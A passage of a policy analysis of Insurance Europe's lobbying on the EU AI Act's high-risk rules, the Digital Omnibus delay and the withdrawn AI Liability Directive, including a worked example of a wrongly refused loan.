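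The associations supported their case with a footnote saying the European Central Bank had stated that simple techniques, used alone and under human supervision, "are not risky". This supports leaving such models off the high-risk list, which the EU could have done without changing the definition of AI, but it does not show that the models fall outside that definition.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under this proposal, the duties for Annex III uses would start six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest.

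Insurance Europe welcomed the delay but saw two problems. The amendment might not pass before August, in which case insurers would have to comply without the standards. Even if it did pass, they would not know when the six months would begin. In March 2026, Insurance Europe therefore asked for the postponement to be separated from the rest of the Omnibus and fast-tracked, with a fixed start date. If the standards were not ready by then, it wanted the duties to start six months after they became available. *Supporting Innovation and Consumer Protection in Insurance*, its one-page summary from the following month, again asked for a fixed date and a guarantee that the supporting measures would come first.

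Insurance Europe obtained a postponement of the Annex III duties, which now start on 2 December 2027, but no guarantee that the standards will be finished by then. Lawmakers did not pass the postponement separately, and the whole amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the old deadline, so Insurance Europe's concern about timing was justified.

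Borrowers and policyholders get the protections 16 months later than planned, a delay that Finance Watch warned against in 2025. Some may wait longer, because banks and insurers often keep models for years, and the high-risk rules cover a model in use before the start date only if its design later changes significantly.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Insurance Europe's first choice was to abolish the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It argued that the FRIA overlaps with the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. It also objected that most other private companies do not have to carry out an FRIA. This difference is hard to justify, because a private employer that uses AI to choose between job applicants can also do serious harm. But that could equally be a reason to extend the duty to employers.

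As a second option, Insurance Europe proposed requiring a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) only where a company had not done a data protection assessment. This would have nearly abolished the requirement for its members, who usually need a data protection assessment anyway because pricing life or health insurance for individuals uses personal data, often about their health. The proposal could also have left fundamental rights questions beyond personal data unexamined, though Insurance Europe acknowledged that a FRIA covers them.

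Its last option was to combine the two assessments in one document, with an official form that doesn't require the same information twice. This is the most reasonable of the three. The original AI Act already partly allows for this, because where a data protection assessment meets part of the duty, the FRIA only has to complement it. The Omnibus kept the FRIA for both banks and insurers.

### Registration and data on bias

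The Commission had also proposed that providers no longer have to register systems they consider exempt from high-risk status under Article 6(3). Insurance Europe supported this and expected insurers to benefit more than most. It said most of insurers' potentially high-risk systems only do preparatory work, such as extracting data or summarising documents. If so, the high-risk duties will affect fewer of their systems than the complaints about the burden suggest.

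Dropping the registration requirement would have saved companies very little. Insurance Europe cited a Commission estimate that about 222,750 companies might have to register systems, that 20% of them could be exempt, and that dropping the requirement would save up to €148,500 a year in total, or at most about €3.30 for each exempt company. The public would have lost a way to see which systems companies had decided to exempt. The enacted text keeps the requirement.

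Insurance Europe had more success with data for detecting bias. To check whether a pricing model disadvantages an ethnic minority, an insurer may need to know customers' ethnic origin, which the GDPR generally forbids it to process. The original AI Act allowed an exception only for high-risk systems and where strictly necessary. The Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to deployers as well as providers, which Insurance Europe welcomed. The enacted text widens the exception but keeps the strict necessity requirement. The AI Act therefore does not simply duplicate existing law, because it gives insurers a legal basis that existing law did not clearly provide.

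### Guidelines on high-risk uses

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but in March Insurance Europe was still asking it to publish them promptly. A draft followed later that year, with examples on fraud detection and medical summaries, but even final guidelines would not bind the courts.

The effect on insurers depends largely on how widely the Commission interprets "life and health insurance". In 2024, Insurance Europe asked the Commission to leave out accident, critical illness and loss-of-livelihood cover, and to limit life insurance to policies that pay out on death. The request is weakest for critical illness cover, which pays out when a customer is diagnosed with a listed disease. Insurers need much the same medical information to price it as they do for life insurance, and a mistake could deny cover to the same people.

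Insurance Europe also wanted "risk assessment and pricing" to mean "premium setting". It reasonably pointed out that insurers assess many financial and economic risks unrelated to an individual customer. But taken literally, its wording would not cover a model that only decides whom to refuse. A year earlier, Insurance Europe had argued that eligibility decisions were the ones the law should target.

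## Whether AI needs its own liability law

The AI Act sets duties for companies but gives people no right to damages when an AI system harms them. They have to claim damages under other laws, often national fault rules. Fault rules usually require the injured person to prove that someone acted wrongly and that this caused the damage.

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), or AILD, would have made claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove. The Commission feared that victims would give up because complex, opaque systems made it too hard and expensive to find out what had gone wrong. It was also concerned that liability was discouraging companies from adopting AI. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started cited liability as an obstacle, more than cited any other external obstacle.

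### What the Commission proposed

The AILD covered only claims that were based on fault and did not arise from a contract. National law would still have defined fault and decided which losses a court could compensate. The proposal mainly changed what a claimant had to prove, and how:

1. **Disclosure of evidence.** A person who suspected that a high-risk system had harmed them would first ask the company for evidence. If it refused, they could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing, by presenting facts that made a claim plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and had to take trade secrets into account.
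2. **Presumed breach of duty.** If a company disobeyed such an order after the victim had sued it, the court would presume that the company had breached the duty in question.
3. **Presumed causation.** Once the claimant had established fault, the court would presume that it had led to the AI system's output, if this was reasonably likely. The claimant still had to prove that the output caused the damage.
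4. **Later review.** Five years after the deadline for national implementation, the Commission would consider whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault and need insurance.

A company could rebut both presumptions. If a system was not high-risk, the disclosure rules did not apply, and the court could presume causation only if proving it would be excessively difficult for the claimant.

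Only some breaches of the AI Act would have helped a claimant. For example, a provider's failure to file a document with an authority would not have triggered the presumption of causation in a claim for physical injury. A claimant suing the deployer of a high-risk system could have relied on the deployer's failure to use or monitor the system as instructed, or on the deployer's use of irrelevant input data. The Commission's 2024 update, which the Council of the EU circulated to governments, added the use of insufficiently representative input data to these grounds.

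### How the Product Liability Directive differs

The Commission proposed the AILD alongside a revision of the Product Liability Directive (PLD), which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. Lawmakers adopted the revision in 2024 as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026.

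| | AILD (withdrawn) | Revised PLD |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Fault | A defective product, without fault |
| Who could be liable | Anyone at fault, including deployers | Manufacturers and, in some cases, importers, distributors and others |
| Who could claim for their own losses | People and companies | People only |
| Losses covered | Whatever national law compensates | Death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use |
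| Disclosure | High-risk AI only, but also before a lawsuit and from third parties | Any product, but only from the defendant during a lawsuit |
| Presumptions | Breach of duty; link between fault and output | Defect; link between defect and damage |

The limits on which losses are covered matter most for banks and insurers. Under this directive's preamble, purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves lead to liability. These are the main harms from an unfair credit score or insurance premium.

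### From amendments to withdrawal

In January 2022, before the Commission proposed the AILD, Insurance Europe warned that substantial changes to the PLD could make certain risks difficult to insure, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Major rule changes could undermine insurers' ability to cover certain risks* (2022).

In its first key messages on the AILD, Insurance Europe asked for amendments, not withdrawal. It wanted lawmakers to limit the directive to high-risk systems and to "actual failures" of those systems. It also asked for objective criteria for judging causation and specific requirements to restrict disclosure, and it opposed compulsory insurance.

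The limit to actual failures could have excluded many discrimination complaints, since a biased pricing model may work exactly as its developer intended. Insurance Europe also lobbied to remove insurance from the AI Act's high-risk list. If both requests had succeeded, the AILD would not have covered insurers' pricing models at all.

On 31 October 2024, Insurance Europe (2024) called for the AILD proposal to be withdrawn. The EU's revised PLD dated from eight days earlier, and in the accompanying paper Insurance Europe questioned what the AILD would add to it. It kept its earlier requests in case the proposal went ahead.

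Insurance Europe may also have feared a broader law than the Commission had proposed. Six weeks earlier, Parliament had published a study recommending that the AILD also cover general-purpose AI and other software, according to *AI liability directive*, Parliament's page tracking the proposal. The study also recommended making evidence easier to obtain. Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* reports that most claimants would only have had to show that they had suffered damage and that an AI system was involved.

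In its January 2025 update, Insurance Europe added that withdrawing the AILD would fit the Commission's promise to reduce regulation, and that lawmakers should first see how the PLD worked. It saw no proof that harms outside the PLD would be central to future AI claims. There was little evidence of this, but successful claims could also be lacking because victims cannot prove their cases, the problem the Commission proposed the AILD to address. Since the revised PLD covers only products introduced from December 2026, useful evidence of its effects probably won't be available until about 2030.

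The update also responded to Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who was Parliament's rapporteur for the proposal. In December 2024, Voss had suggested turning the directive into a regulation, because governments would implement a directive in different ways. Insurance Europe objected that this would override national legal traditions, which governments had defended in the PLD negotiations. The objection was politically realistic. But Insurance Europe also complained that national laws would still differ under the AILD, so claimants would look for the most favourable country to sue in, and a regulation could have reduced that problem.

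### How well the objections hold up

The AILD would have overlapped with the PLD when defective software injured someone, because the victim could have sued the manufacturer under either law. Insurance Europe argued that this would confuse victims and that having to prove fault could stop some from getting compensation. But the PLD leaves national fault law in place, so victims have both options even without the AILD, which would have made fault claims easier.

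Insurance Europe also claimed that the AILD would treat a breach of the AI Act as a failure in itself, even without fault under national law. This is partly right, because certain breaches would have counted as fault when a court decided whether to presume causation. But the court would also have had to find it reasonably likely that the breach influenced the AI system's output, and the claimant would have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

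The complaint about vague thresholds is fairer. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), also criticised terms such as "plausibility" and "excessive difficulty", though partly because she thought claimants would struggle to show that a claim was plausible. But the revised PLD, which Insurance Europe considered sufficient, uses much the same terms, so companies still have to argue about what those terms mean even though the AILD was withdrawn.

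Insurance Europe predicted that making claims easier would lead to more lawsuits, which would raise premiums and discourage insurers from offering cover. It gave no figures, but some increase in premiums seems likely. Part of that increase would be intended, because without the law, victims who cannot prove a valid claim bear the loss themselves. The European Commission expected more predictable rules to make AI liability easier to insure. Both could be right, because insurers may be more willing to cover a risk they can predict and still charge more for it.

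Insurers had a stake in the outcome because they use AI themselves and could be sued over it, and because they pay when companies with liability insurance lose a case. They could also have benefited from the AILD, which would have let an insurer that had compensated a victim take over the victim's claim. For example, a health insurer could have used the easier rules of proof to recover the cost of treatment after an AI error. Insurance Europe did not mention this benefit in its papers.

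### Compulsory insurance

The AILD would only have required the Commission to consider compulsory insurance in a review about seven years after the directive took effect. Insurance Europe still opposed the idea of compulsory insurance. Parliament had suggested it for some AI systems in 2020. In the Commission's consultation, consumer groups, academics and members of the public strongly supported combining it with liability without fault.

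According to Insurance Europe, compulsory insurance works only if the risks are similar, insurers have enough data, and there is enough competition and reinsurance. Car insurance shows why the first two matter. If past records show that 100,000 similar drivers each have a 5% chance of making a claim in a year, an insurer can expect about 5,000 claims, and chance alone will rarely change the total by more than 150. An insurer covering a new diagnostic system at 50 hospitals might not know whether to expect one claim a year or ten, and records from warehouse robots would not help.

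The insurer would therefore charge a high premium or refuse cover, and if insurance were compulsory, a refusal would stop the hospital from using the system. Insurance Europe also pointed out that there is no register of AI operators like those for vehicles, so it would be hard to tell who needed a policy. It also feared that insured companies would do less to prevent harm.

These are good reasons not to require insurance for all AI, but weaker reasons not to require it for one well-understood type of system, and the review would have considered only "certain AI systems". The concern about prevention also applies to voluntary insurance, and insurers can respond by making customers pay part of each claim. Insurance Europe also did not address the main reason for compulsory insurance, which is that a small company can cause more harm than it can pay for.

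### The case for a separate law

According to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, Voss acknowledged in July 2024 that the AILD overlapped with the PLD but saw enough "loopholes" to continue with the proposal. After the Commission announced the withdrawal, Voss warned that 27 different national systems would now govern AI liability. SCL's *European Commission issues work programme for 2025* quotes him as calling this a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only big technology companies.

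His adviser Kai Zenner argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025) that existing product laws do not deal adequately with bias and discrimination. He also cited a parliamentary estimate that reforming civil liability could add up to €498.3 billion to the EU economy by 2030. That figure is of little use for judging the AILD because it refers to a general overhaul of the rules. The Commission estimated that its proposal would add €0.5–1.1 billion to the value of the AI market.

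The differences between countries matter especially for credit scoring. Frattone cites a 2014 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret. She argues that victims lose more from the withdrawal than companies do, because companies would have needed advice on each country's liability law even with the AILD.

Other academic criticism partly supports Insurance Europe. In Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, law professor Mindy Duffourc points out that the AILD did not define fault. If a doctor uses an opaque but generally accurate system and it harms a patient, it may be unclear who, if anyone, was at fault. She expects national courts to adapt, and thinks harmonisation may work better if it grows out of their experience. But unlike Insurance Europe, which thought the AILD did too much, she mostly criticises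 it for doing too little.

### A wrongly refused loan

A self-employed translator might apply to a bank for a €15,000 loan over five years at 6% interest. The bank trained its AI system on too few self-employed borrowers, so the system underestimates how likely she is to repay and automatically refuses her. Another lender charges her 11%, which raises her monthly payment from about €290 to €326 and costs her almost €2,200 extra over the five years.

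She could not recover the extra interest under the revised PLD. The bank would count as a manufacturer because it built the software for its own use, but the PLD does not cover purely economic loss. It does cover medically recognised mental illness, but even if the refusal had caused one, she would have to show that the system was not as safe as people are entitled to expect, a test better suited to a faulty car than to a credit score.

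Under national fault law, the result would depend on where she lived. German law, for example, compensates purely economic loss in fewer situations than French law. She would also have to prove that the bank was at fault in training the system and that this fault lowered her score. Consumer credit law entitles her to an explanation of the decision, but the explanation is unlikely to reveal which borrowers were missing from the training data.

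The AILD would have helped her with the evidence. She could have asked the bank for the relevant records and, if it refused, gone to court to get them. If the records showed that the training data fell short of the AI Act's requirements, the court could have presumed that this had lowered her score. The bank could have won by showing that a properly trained system would have refused her too. She would also have had to prove that the refusal led to the extra interest, and whether she could recover it would still have depended on national law.

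The AILD might not have helped her if a loan officer had made the final decision. Its preamble excluded harm caused by a human decision when the AI system had only provided information or advice, because the claimant could then trace the harm to a person. Frattone thinks courts could have limited this exclusion by following the SCHUFA ruling on lenders that rely heavily on a score. Otherwise, a bank might have avoided the AILD by having an officer approve each result.

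Insurance Europe argued that the GDPR already protects consumers. This argument holds up well if a bank rejects a loan applicant because her file contains someone else's missed payment, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and provides for damages. It is weaker when the bank's data about her is correct and the problem is in other borrowers' records.

### How the proposal ended

The Commission still supported the AILD in July 2024, when it sent lawmakers the updated text. On 11 February 2025, it announced plans to withdraw the proposal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the Commission's reason, "No foreseeable agreement", and its promise to assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach.

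Lawmakers had hardly tried to agree on the AILD. They had suspended work on it until they finished the AI Act, and Parliament's legal affairs committee, which led on the proposal, did not plan to vote until January 2026. But governments had shown little interest from the start, Sasdelli reports. According to LexisNexis, the Commission added the AILD to its withdrawal list at the last minute under pressure from Henna Virkkunen, its head of digital policy, as part of its push for simpler rules.

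Virkkunen argued that the AILD would have fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Voss thought that withdrawing it would cause fragmentation. The AILD would have left differences between countries because it set only minimum standards, but those differences already existed, so Voss had the better argument.

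Parliament was divided. *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Parliament's internal market committee voted a week after the announcement to keep working on AI liability. On 20 May, however, the same committee rejected the Commission's text by 32 votes to 15, though only in an opinion for the legal affairs committee (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*). The opinion's drafter, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, had already called the AILD "premature and unnecessary" in January, before the Commission's announcement (Euronews, *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules*).

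The Commission approved the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive on 16 July 2025. The withdrawal took effect when it was published on 6 October, as did the withdrawal of some 30 other proposals listed in the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the directive's withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

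Insurance Europe got the withdrawal it had asked for, but there is little evidence that its lobbying caused the decision. Technology companies also argued that the PLD was enough, as Kroet reported, and several political groups in Parliament opposed the AILD. Frattone adds that American pressure may have played a part, since Vice President JD Vance had just criticised the EU's approach to AI at a summit in Paris. Insurance Europe's call in October 2024 came before the Commission's decision and cited the same goal, simplification. But the Commission's stated reasons did not include Insurance Europe's more distinctive warning that insurers might stop offering cover.

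The Commission does not appear to have proposed a replacement. The European Parliament's page on the AILD listed none in April 2026.
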